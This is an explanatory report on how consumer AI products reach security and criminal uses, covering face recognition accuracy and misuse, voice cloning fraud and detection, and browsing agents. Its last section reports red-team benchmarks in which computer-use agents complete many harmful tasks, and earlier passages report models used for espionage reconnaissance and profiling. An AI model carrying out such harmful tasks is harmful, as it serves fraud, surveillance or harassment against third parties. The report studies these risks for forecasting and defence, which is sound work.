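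Error rates on good photos are now very low. Idemia, a French supplier, matched 99.88 percent of faces in the 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, which covers results from February 2023. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives NEC a miss rate of 0.15 percent at a false positive identification rate of 0.1 percent. NEC missed 9.7 percent at that setting in 2013, though the two tests may have used different databases.

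In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in the 12-million mugshot test and had cut its errors on visa photos by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers are narrowing. A month later, a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose high in the search rankings, as Singal (2026) reports in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*. An agency that one supplier turns away can now easily find another that is nearly as good.

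Different security uses became practical at different levels of accuracy. Investigators needed the least accuracy, because they search for one face at a time and can check the candidates by hand. The 2013 software put the right person first in about 96 percent of searches, which was more than enough for this work. SecureIDNews' *NIST* reported that when NIST published those results in 2014, Grother listed surveillance, criminal investigations and social media tagging among the uses of the same algorithms.

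Checking every driving-licence application for duplicates, or every traveller against a watch list, requires a cut-off, since nobody can look through 50 candidates for each person. At the 0.1 percent setting, the software would have missed about one wanted person in ten in 2013 and about one in sixty in 2018. Some agencies would have accepted the 2013 figure. By 2018 the software was clearly good enough for automatic watch lists if people faced the camera in decent light.

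Matching faces in crowds and drone footage took longer because those faces are turned away, shaded or half hidden. Grother and colleagues found in 2018 that a person often still had to judge whether a match was real for at least a tenth of the photos, because of ageing or poor image quality. Grother has since put his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others and searched for it with other photos of himself. Leading programs from about 2023 ranked the portrait first when he searched with a photo of himself in sunglasses, and with another in which his head was turned 60 degrees. In 2026, leading programs did the same with a full profile. These searches involved only one man and are not a systematic measurement, but they suggest that the software became useful for faces not posed for the camera in the early 2020s, several years after it could reliably match mugshots.

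### One wanted person among ten thousand

Even very accurate software can produce mostly wrong alerts when few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose that 10,000 people pass a checkpoint in a day and one of them is on a watch list. The system finds 95 percent of listed people and has a false positive identification rate of 0.1 percent. It will flag about 10 innocent people (9,999 × 0.001) and, on average, 0.95 listed ones. The share of alerts that are right is

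0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10) = about 9 percent.

If 50 of the 10,000 people are on the list, the same software finds 47.5 of them and still flags about 10 innocent people, so about 83 percent of alerts are right. These figures, like those in the table, are hypothetical.

| Listed people among 10,000 | False positive identification rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
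| 1 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 47.5 | 10 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.95 | 100 | 1% |

The third row is optimistic, because a stricter cut-off would also miss more of the listed people. The last row can result from a longer list alone, with no change to the cut-off. If a list of 1,000 names gives a rate of wrong alerts of 0.1 percent, a list of 10,000 gives about 1 percent. An army that expands its list this much by adding people who never come near the checkpoint will get about ten times as many wrong alerts and no more correct ones.

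The false match rate also depends on who is walking past. Grother shows that one program from 2023, at a single cut-off, wrongly matched young Polish men with each other about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. Some Chinese programs do well on Chinese faces, so the mix of training photos probably explains part of the gap. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that such differences remained in September 2026. A supplier's figure of 0.1 percent may therefore be far too low for the people at a particular checkpoint.

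As with the intercepted phone calls, a system whose alerts are 91 percent wrong can still be worth using. A soldier who stops people at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the wanted one. With the system, his chance is about 1 in 11.5, roughly 870 times better. If he spends two minutes checking each person's papers, the wrong alerts take up 20 minutes of his day. But if he arrests everyone the system flags, it does serious harm, because he arrests about ten wrong people a day. How accurate the system must be to be worth using depends on what happens after an alert, which product testers can't tell from their scores.

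Shops have had the same problem. In December 2023 the FTC barred Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, from using face recognition for surveillance for the next five years, after its system for spotting shoplifters had produced thousands of false matches.

### Google Photos in Gaza

Frenkel reported in the New York Times in March 2024 that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, ran a face recognition programme in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The programme relied on software from Corsight, an Israeli company. According to Frenkel, the software struggled with grainy footage and obscured faces, so officers also uploaded photos of known people to Google Photos. One officer said Google's product was better at matching people when only a small part of the face was visible. The Intercept adds that Google Photos helped the Israelis make a "hit list" of people they believed had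 taken part in the attack.

The officer's preference for Google Photos is surprising, because Corsight sells face recognition and Google Photos is a free consumer product. Family albums may be the reason. To organize them well, Google has to match the faces of children who are partly hidden by hats, objects or other people. These photos resemble a crowd at a checkpoint more closely than mugshots do, because faces in a crowd are also often partly hidden.

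But the preference is one unnamed officer's opinion, and there are no public error rates for either product in Gaza. An opinion is also least reliable when faces are hidden or grainy. Grother shows that turning a face away from the camera increases both misses and wrong matches, and that a tiny 32-by-24-pixel image can get a high match score with a different person's face. An officer who gets a name from half a face will probably be impressed, and he may never learn that the name was wrong.

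Reports of errors come from people who suffered them and from insiders. Israeli soldiers arrested and beat Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet, after face recognition picked him out. They later released him without charge, and he told the Times that soldiers had called the arrest a "mistake". The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* cites whistleblowers who claimed that the system had flagged civilians as wanted militants, which led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. It also gives a reported error rate of 10 percent for Lavender, but Lavender scores people on data such as their communications, so this figure doesn't measure how accurate the face matching was.

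Google's rules forbid using Photos to promote activities that cause "serious and immediate harm to people". When The Intercept asked how the military's use of Photos fitted with that rule, a Google spokesperson declined to answer, described Photos as a free product that groups similar faces, and did not reply to further questions. In 2022 another spokesperson had told the magazine Defense One that Google's AI principles applied only to "custom AI work". On that reading, the principles did not cover officers who just opened a Photos account.

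### What Google, Facebook and Meta held back

Google had worried about face search long before Gaza. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then its chairman, said that the company had built technology that could recognise people from a photo but had held it back because people could use it in very bad ways. Facebook made an app that let employees point a phone at a colleague and see their name, but never released it. In November 2021 Facebook shut down the system that suggested names for faces in customers' photos, and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

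Both companies ruled out using face matching to name strangers. Google Photos kept within that limit, and so did the officers in Gaza, because they already had the names.

Clearview AI, a small American start-up founded in 2017, built the kind of tool that Google and Facebook had held back. It copied more than three billion photos from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other sites, and let police search them by face. When the reporter Kashmir Hill revealed this in the New York Times in January 2020, the company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. Two years later it gave Ukraine free access, and officials there used the tool to identify dead Russian soldiers, among other things. A legal settlement in 2022 stopped the company from selling its database to most private companies in the United States, but still allowed it to sell to police.

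Clearview uses a cut-off even for investigations. In Grother's illustration, a first search at a strict setting returns nothing, and the officer can then choose a looser one, which returns two leads. This is more careful than always showing 50 faces, but an officer under pressure has an obvious reason to choose the looser setting. Clearview's software also has trouble matching adults to photos of them as children. In a NIST test of its February 2024 version on border photos, it missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men when the stored picture showed them in their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later.

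Anyone can now buy face search from PimEyes and similar websites without a police contract. Schmidt's decision may have delayed face search products by a few years, and it kept one of the world's largest collections of named faces out of the first ones, but it could not stop a competitor from collecting faces elsewhere.

#### NameTag

Meta came close to releasing face matching for smart glasses. Its NameTag software would have turned faces captured by the glasses into templates, compared them with profiles stored on the wearer's phone, and notified the wearer of any match. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software also stored the faces it did not recognise. Meta had earlier said, "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not" (quoted in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*).

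Outsiders predicted the harmful uses before any customer had the feature. In February 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, warned the FTC and state officials that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship and medical clinics, as EPIC's *WIRED* (2026) recounts. In April, more than 70 groups asked Meta to scrap NameTag because stalkers and abusers could use it, according to EPIC. Meta had also foreseen the objections. TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses* reports that Meta considered a quiet launch during a "dynamic political environment".

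On 4 June 2026 WIRED revealed that parts of NameTag were already in the glasses' companion app. Meta removed them the next day but denied that the article was the reason. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (22 September 2026) reports no change since then. Meta has called the feature "purely exploratory" and said it had reached no final decision, which leaves it free to bring NameTag back.

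### Ring's search for lost dogs

Ring's Search Party, the real counterpart of the invented lost-pet app, uses customers' outdoor cameras to look for dogs rather than faces. Ring turned it on by default. When Ring advertised the feature during the Super Bowl in February 2026, many viewers were alarmed, because a network that can look for a dog on every street could presumably look for a person.

Ring answered that Search Party cannot process people's biometric data. Within days it called off a planned partnership with Flock Safety, a company whose number-plate cameras are popular with police, saying that the work would take too much time and money. 404 Media then published an email from Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, telling staff that Search Party was for finding dogs first and that he could imagine such technology almost eliminating crime in neighbourhoods.

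The viewers' fear is technically reasonable. A neighbourhood-wide search for a person requires sending one search to thousands of privately owned cameras and recognising the person in the footage. The first part is the difficult one, and Search Party already does it. Ring also has software that recognises people. Its Familiar Faces feature, released in December 2025, tells customers which of the people they have labelled is at the door. There is no public evidence that Ring has connected the two features or plans to. If it did, police could ask for a search for a suspect without any change to the cameras.

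### What a scan would have flagged

When Google Photos launched in May 2015, a reviewer reading its test results would have seen scores for how often the software put a face in the right album. The closest security task is an investigator searching a collection of photos for a known face, and NIST's figures from the year before showed that face recognition software was already good enough for it. That task would have been over its threshold in the register on the day of the launch, more than eight years before the programme in Gaza.

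The reviewer would probably have had to write "not measured" for a checkpoint. NIST's November 2018 report should have prompted a second look, because it found that the best programs missed only 1.6 percent of people at the 0.1 percent setting. The report came out about five years before the first reports of face scans at checkpoints in Gaza.

A sensible reviewer doing the scan would probably have wrongly ranked this use near the bottom, though, assuming that an intelligence service has better tools than a free photo app. The team could have caught this mistake by testing the product on the kind of pictures an intelligence service would use. In perhaps a week, it could have photographed a few hundred consenting employees in a crowd, partly hidden and at the resolution of a drone camera, and compared its own software with a specialist product.

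By 2018 many developers had software that could pick one face out of millions, but a newcomer like Clearview still needed a large collection of faces with names attached. Anyone could copy such a collection from social media, and a register that recorded only accuracy would not have included this risk. Schmidt's 2011 warning came about eight years before police began using Clearview widely, which left plenty of time to make the copying harder.

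A consumer test of NameTag is almost a security test already, because the feature's purpose is to name the person in front of the wearer, which is also what a stalker wants. A reviewer could have flagged it from the first planning document. The time to flag Ring was December 2025, when its cameras had both a search across the neighbourhood and a program for recognising people. Reviewing the two features separately could have missed the risk, since each team could have truthfully reported that its own feature did not search the neighbourhood for people.

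## Worked case: voice cloning

Voice cloning makes a computer speak in a particular person's voice. Face matching mostly interested states and the police, who hold large files of named faces. Cloning has so far attracted more criminals, because it takes only a short recording and somebody to call. Impersonators rely on the fact that most people treat a familiar voice as proof of who is speaking.

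### How a system copies a voice

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) outlines a typical design. A network called an encoder turns a sample of someone's speech into numbers that capture features such as tone, accent and rhythm. A second network, the decoder, produces new speech with those features from either typed text (text-to-speech) or a recording of someone else talking (voice conversion). The sample can be short because the system has already learned from many other speakers how voices vary.

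In 2018, researchers at Google built a voice-cloning system around an encoder they had trained to tell speakers apart, as voice login does. The numbers the encoder produced to distinguish speakers were also good enough to copy their voices. This probably helps explain why cloned voices do well against voice login.

The consumer uses include audiobooks, dubbing and restoring lost speech. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes early tests of Voice Engine, a model that clones a voice from a 15-second sample. An education company used it to read to children, and a video company used it to translate speakers into other languages in their own voices. Doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. She could no longer record a suitable sample, so they took one from a video recorded for a school project.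 Short samples also help an impersonator, who can use an old clip of someone who would never agree to record one for him.

### What product scores mean to other users

Product teams usually report how much a clone resembles the speaker, how natural it sounds, how much audio it needs, how long it takes to respond and what it costs. For example, *It's not a representation of me* (2025) asked listeners to rate the naturalness of clones from ElevenLabs and Speechify on a scale of 1 to 100, and to judge how well they matched the speech style of a recorded voice. The same measures matter to other users for different reasons.

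| Measure | What a customer wants | What an impersonator needs | What a propaganda unit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | An audiobook in the author's own voice | Enough to convince one listener | A close match to fake a leader's speech; none for an anonymous narrator |
| Naturalness | Ten pleasant hours | Half a convincing minute, often by phone | Fluent narration in every target language |
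| Audio needed | Little time in a studio | A clip the target has already made public | Seldom a problem, since leaders speak in public for hours |
| Delay | Quick replies from an assistant | About a second or less on a live call | Irrelevant for videos and broadcasts |
| Price | A low cost per finished hour | Little compared with the possible theft | A low cost per video, across many videos |

A voice clone that makes an audible mistake once a minute would ruin an audiobook, but an impersonator leaving a 20-second voicemail can generate several versions and send the best one. Ordinary phone lines also cut off high and low frequencies, which may hide flaws that an audiobook listener would hear through headphones.

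Voice-cloning products differ widely in price and in how much audio they need. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a free program that needs between 30 seconds and two minutes of speech and about ten minutes of computing. It prices ElevenLabs at about $0.73 per voice and a service from the Chinese company Aliyun at about $645. A reviewer should record the cheapest product that is good enough, because an attacker will look for it.

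At $0.73, the clone is probably not the main expense. Suppose a fraudster spends half an hour finding a woman's phone number, her son's name and a clip of the son talking. If he values his time at $4 an hour, the search costs him $2, nearly three times as much as the clone. A tool that did the search for him would therefore save him more than a free clone would.

### Live calls and recordings

Delay matters on a live call because people answer each other quickly. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues measured replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about a fifth of a second. A fraudster who types a 12-word answer at 40 words a minute takes 18 seconds, and even a frightened parent would notice the silence. He can blame a bad line only once or twice.

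With voice conversion, the fraudster doesn't have to type, because the software changes his voice as he speaks. If he instead connects text-to-speech to a language model that writes the replies, he doesn't have to type or talk, so he could run many calls at once. A team that measured only the delay of its speech software would miss this risk.

None of this applies to a recording. A propaganda unit can spend all day producing a two-minute speech, and an attacker who leaves a voicemail doesn't have to answer questions.

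To impersonate someone on a live call, an attacker also needs to know what that person would say, which no product score measures. In September 2024, US Senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller's questions made Cardin suspicious, and he ended the call.

### Can listeners tell?

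Researchers have asked listeners whether a cloned voice sounds like the right person and whether it sounds human. Impersonators mostly need the voice to sound like the right person, but they also need the listener not to start wondering whether it is human.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 people without mentioning AI and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) also asked about identity, using recordings of 100 public figures and a newer cloning product.

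In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to label 40 real voices and 40 clones as human or AI-generated. A second experiment added 40 AI voices not based on any particular person. The study with the most listeners, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgements through an online game with speech from 138 systems, old and new.

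| Study | Listeners | Answer | Given for real speech | Given for AI speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | "Same person" | 100% (median listener) | 83% (median listener) |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | "Same person" | 69% | 59% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | "Real" | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | 50 | "Human" | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | 50 | "Human" | 72% | 70% |
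| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | "Real" | 64% | 29% |

Clones look much less convincing in Tang and Groh's study partly because listeners often failed to match even two genuine recordings of the same person. People sound different from one interview to the next. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips through one web application, probably in one sitting, which would have made the clips easier to match.

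The last row includes many older systems. Müller and Choong's players mistook speech from commercial products for real speech 39 percent of the time, the same share as in Barrington's study. Lavan and colleagues got much higher figures, perhaps because they gave the software about four minutes of each voice and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned clips, which took away some of the clues for telling them apart.

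Players were about as good at spotting fakes as those in a similar game in 2021, but worse at recognising real speech, with accuracy falling from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. They seem to have become more suspicious of all speech. Practice raised overall accuracy only from 67 to 71 percent, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) likewise finds that training helps listeners modestly.

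Most of these listeners did not know the speakers, whereas a mother has heard her son's voice for twenty years and should be harder to fool. But she is also not taking a listening test, and she may be half asleep, the line may be bad, and the caller may be crying. A company could measure the net effect by phoning employees' relatives and playing some of them a clone, after everyone has consented to take part in a study of calls. The use threshold for mass fraud is low in any case, because the fraud can succeed even if most calls fail.

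### Voice login and automatic detectors

Some banks let customers identify themselves on the phone by voice. Hong and colleagues tested a verification program with cloned voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set it to accept only one stranger in 10,000, yet it accepted between 43 and 83 percent of the clones, depending on which of three free cloning programs had made them. The test favored the attacker by providing 20 minutes of speech from each target. The abstract also mentions commercial verification systems, but the researchers trained this one themselves, so the percentages don't apply directly to any bank.

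In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own bank account with a clone of his voice. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites security audits in which synthetic speech defeated login systems that banks were using. Login suits an attacker because he learns at once whether the clone worked, but a bank can defend against this by asking for a second proof of identity.

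A bank could also add software that detects synthetic speech. Researchers often rate detectors by their *equal error rate*, the share of fake clips a detector misses when it is set to wrongly flag an equal share of real ones. A rate of 50 percent is no better than chance. Hong and colleagues' best detector scored 0.83 percent on speech from the cloning programs it was trained on and 24.84 percent on speech from eight systems that were not in its training data.

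In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested eleven research detectors on clips of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages. Equal error rates were between 40 and 50 percent, although most of these detectors had scored below 2 percent on an older laboratory test. When the researchers retrained one design on more varied speech, its lowest equal error rate was still about 28 percent.

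Commercial detectors can do far better, at least on clean audio. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports October 2026 results for 28 detectors on 4,524 short clips. The best made three errors, and 13 were at least 95 percent accurate. The weakest commercial product was 71 percent accurate and flagged more than half of the real speech as fake. Nine of the eleven publicly downloadable detectors scored between 48 and 63 percent, which agrees with Li and colleagues' poor results for free tools.

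The paper comes from the company that won, but an independent firm, Podonos, kept the correct answers and did the scoring. A more serious problem is that vendors now see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, so bad results may be missing. Podonos has also made versions of the clips that sound like phone calls, but it has not published the results for them, which a bank would need most.

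### Consent checks

A cloning company can also try to stop misuse earlier by checking that the speaker agreed. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six products. Four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked customers to confirm, by ticking a box or similar, that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the testers easily cloned a voice from public audio with these four. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better safeguards, but the testers considered Descript's recorded consent statement easy to get around, and Resemble AI's safeguards were not reliable. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called on the companies to strengthen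 their safeguards.

Later in 2025, Consumer Reports told a US Senate subcommittee that many of the services did not collect identifying information from customers who made clones. Without that information, police have little to help them trace a fraudster. Consumer Reports does not appear to have published a second test, so some of these products may have improved since.

Consent checks on commercial voice-cloning services are worth having, even though people can avoid them by running free programs on their own computers. People often choose the tool that takes the least trouble, and a check is useful even if it stops only them. The man who made the fake Biden recording in 2024 used ElevenLabs, although free programs already existed. A developer can test a consent check in an afternoon by asking an employee to clone a consenting colleague's voice without the colleague's help.

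### Warnings, releases and incidents

The warnings about cloned voices are much older than the products.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | William Arkin reports in the Washington Post that a scientist at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, has imitated a general from a ten-minute recording | Military interest |
| November 2016 | Adobe demonstrates VoCo, which needs about 20 minutes of speech, and never sells it | Held back |
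| April 2017 | Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, copies politicians' voices from about a minute of speech and warns of misuse | Warning |
| 2018–2019 | Google publishes its method; a student in Belgium releases a free version | Open release |
| March 2019 | Fraudsters take €220,000 from a British energy company, whose insurer blames a cloned voice | Suspected fraud |
| January 2023 | Microsoft describes VALL-E, which needs three seconds of speech, but doesn't release it; ElevenLabs opens its product to the public | Held back; commercial release |
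| January 2024 | A robocall in President Biden's voice tells Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary | Election interference |
| March 2024 | OpenAI decides not to release Voice Engine widely | Held back |
| Late 2024 | The security company Recorded Future links AI voice-overs to a Russian influence campaign | State use |
| June–July 2025 | Someone imitates Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to ministers and politicians | Impersonation, actor unknown |
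| October–November 2026 | Authorities in Mexico and the United States announce several cases involving cloned voices | Alleged fraud and extortion |

OpenAI had developed Voice Engine by late 2022 and began testing it with a few partners a year later. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell audiences that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices, and OpenAI marked the audio to make it traceable. OpenAI said that anyone releasing such a system broadly should verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices and should block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also urged banks to phase out voice login. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) still left open whether the company would ever deploy the model widely.

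The decision kept another easy tool off the market, but the kind of misuse OpenAI feared had already happened. Two months before the announcement, tens of thousands of voters had received the Biden robocall. According to Barrington and colleagues, the consultant Steven Kramer organised it, and a magician named Paul Carpenter made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, whose plans started at $5 a month. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the phone company that carried the calls $1 million. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges.

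Avatier's *Deepfake voice* recounts an FBI warning from May 2025 that people were using AI voice messages to pose as senior US officials and gain access to personal accounts. In the Rubio case weeks later, the Washington Post reported that the impersonator had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and had left voicemails for at least two of them on the messaging app Signal. Officials said the attempts had failed. The public record does not show who the impersonator was. A foreign intelligence service would have an obvious reason to try this, but so would a criminal or a prankster.

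Evidence of military interest is clearer than evidence of use. In 2023 and 2024 The Intercept found procurement documents in which US special operations forces sought deepfake tools for influence operations and for creating fake people online, with audio. The documents don't show whether the forces went on to use such tools. Recorded Future judged it very likely that the Russian campaign used ElevenLabs for voice-overs. Those voice-overs didn't have to sound like a specific person, so a reviewer who tracked only how closely cloned voices matched real ones would have missed that use.

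The lead time depends on which early sign and which misuse one counts. Lyrebird's demonstration came 23 months before the energy company fraud, if the insurer was right that the voice was cloned, and almost seven years before the Biden robocall, where the maker of the recording is known. ElevenLabs opened only 12 months before the robocall, and internet users were posting fake celebrity recordings within days. Cloning had needed less and less speech since 2016, but misuse became common only when an ordinary person could clone a voice on a website for a few dollars. A reviewer in 2017 could quite easily have foreseen the use and still have badly misjudged when it would happen.

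### How much money do clones help steal?

Nobody has a reliable figure for losses to voice cloning. Victims seldom know whether a voice was synthetic, few record the call, and con artists were posing as relatives long before voice-cloning software existed. The FTC counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2024, but that total covers every method, including letters and text messages.

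Asking victims doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 1,000 people report phone fraud and that 50 of the callers used cloned voices. If the victims judged voices as accurately as Müller and Choong's players, they would correctly report 36 clones and wrongly report 341 human voices as clones, for a total of 377, more than seven times the true number. Victims who had never heard of cloning would report none. In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, a quarter of adults said that they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. Such surveys therefore show more about what people believe than about what happened.

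Criminal cases are better evidence, although most of the recent ones are still accusations. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of stealing about $129 million from companies. The group allegedly sent emails in a chief executive's name, imitated the executive's voice on phone or video calls, and then referred employees to a fake lawyer, whom one defendant played himself using a handwritten script. The cloned voice was one step in the alleged scheme, and we can't tell from the indictment how much the group would have stolen without it.

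The other cases of autumn 2026 also involve people whose voices are easy to find. *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) reports the arrest of a former state treasurer accused of extorting judges, governors and presidential staff. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes an imitation of an American sheriff, and *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning before the midterm elections. These cases fit the idea that finding a voice sample and a suitable victim takes more work than making the clone. But a governor is also much more likely than a grandmother to discover the imitation and get it into the news.

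Banks and company switchboards that already record calls could produce a better estimate. They could run a good detector on recordings of confirmed frauds and on a sample of ordinary calls, then use the results from the ordinary calls to correct for false alarms. The estimate would still leave out calls to private phones, including those in which a fraudster imitates somebody's son.

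## Worked case: agentic browsing and general assistants

A fraudster with a cloned voice still has to find a victim, learn her son's name and work out what to say. An AI assistant that can use the web could do most of this for him. In *agentic browsing*, an AI system uses websites on a user's behalf by reading pages, clicking, typing and logging in. Customers mostly want it for shopping, bookings and paperwork.

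Nobody can list all the uses of a general assistant, because it attempts almost anything a user can describe, whereas a face matcher does one thing. But a forecaster can list the tasks that states and criminals already pay people to do at a computer, and ask which of them an assistant could take over.

### The browsing loop

Suppose a customer asks an agent to reorder last year's contact lenses for less than $60. The agent works in a loop:

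1. It reads the page. The software gives a language model the page's text, a screenshot, or both.
2. It plans. The model compares the page with the request and picks a next step, such as opening the order history.
3. It acts. The software clicks or types whatever the model has picked.
4. It checks. The model reads the page that results. If the lenses now cost $75, it tries another shop or asks the customer what to do.

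A simple errand takes about 30 actions, and a long one can take several hundred.

Comparing lens prices means visiting a dozen unfamiliar websites and noting the same few facts about each. Hackers do much the same during reconnaissance, when they study an organisation's websites before breaking in. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that had the company's Claude model do this with an automated browser.

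Filling in an online form means entering details, submitting them and finding the confirmation email, which are also the steps for creating hundreds of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and saved them for later.

Of an agent's ordinary features, research is perhaps the closest match to a security use. To check up on a plumber called John Harris, an agent has to work out which John Harris he is, read what people have written about him and summarise it. A blackmailer would want the same summary. According to Anthropic, an Iran-linked user built an automated tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

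A developer can't remove the harmful skill in any of these pairs and keep the useful one. The difference is the user's purpose, which the user may not reveal.

### What ordinary tests show

Agents are already good at short errands. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5 percent of the tasks in an older computer-use test, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore introduces 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while a new email changes what it should do.

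Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6 percent of these tasks and scored 54.8 percent with credit for partial progress. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13 percent but used less than a fifth as many tokens. The agents could click and type well, but they forgot conditions, missed messages that arrived midway through a task, and guessed when they should have asked.

Two months later, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported much higher scores of 62.57 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73 percent for Sai, an agent from the company Simular. If those scores count only finished tasks, the best result more than tripled over the summer. If they include partial credit, they should be compared with 54.8 percent, and the improvement is far smaller.

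The cost of a completed task shows what these scores mean to different users. It is the sum of the costs of an attempt and of checking it, divided by the success rate. In this example, which uses invented prices, an attempt costs $5 with Opus or Sai and $1 with GPT-5.5, and a person charges $32 for the same 1.6 hours. The last row assumes that Sai's score counts only finished tasks.

| Agent and success rate | Cost per completed task if checking is free | Cost if checking takes $10 of someone's time |
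|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% | $24 | $73 |
| GPT-5.5, 13% | $8 | $85 |
| Sai, 73% | $7 | $21 |

In June, the agents cost an office manager more than twice as much as a person would, because she has to check an expense claim before sending it. Someone opening fake accounts can tell at once whether an account works, so for him both agents were already cheaper than a person, and the lower-scoring one was better value. Criminals may therefore find a browsing agent worth using some months before ordinary customers do.

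Partial success also matters more to some security users than to ordinary ones. An incomplete file on a dissident may still include her address, whereas an incomplete expense claim is useless. For tasks like this, a reviewer should probably use the 54.8 percent figure rather than the 20.6 percent one.

Prices are also falling. In November, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Anthropic had priced its newest models 20 percent below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the example, cutting the price of a $5 attempt by 20 percent lowers the office manager's break-even success rate only from 47 to 44 percent, because most of her cost is checking. The same price cut reduces the total bill for the man with the fake accounts by a fifth.

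Customers still have good reason to hesitate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### When the user wants the harm

Browsing agents create two dangers, and developers need different tests for each. A user can direct their own agent to do harm, or an outsider can take over someone else's agent.

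To test for the first danger, researchers give agents harmful requests and count how many the agents refuse or complete. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) includes 250 harmful tasks, such as posting false information or harassing someone, which agents attempt on copies of four kinds of website. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses 104 tasks, such as leaking private data from a computer. Anthropic ran its own set of 112 harmful computer-use tasks before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

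| Test | Harmful tasks | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeArena | 250 | GPT-4o | Completed 34.7% |
| SafeArena | 250 | Qwen-2-VL 72B | Completed 27.3% |
| Tian and colleagues | 104 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Completed 59% |
| Anthropic | 112 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Refused 67% |
| Anthropic | 112 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Refused 88% |

All these models are now out of date. The rows also measure different things, because an agent can fail to complete a harmful task either by refusing or by getting lost on the website. Tur and colleagues included 250 harmless tasks partly so that they could tell these apart. The difference is important for forecasting, since

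share of harmful tasks completed = share not refused × success rate on those attempted.

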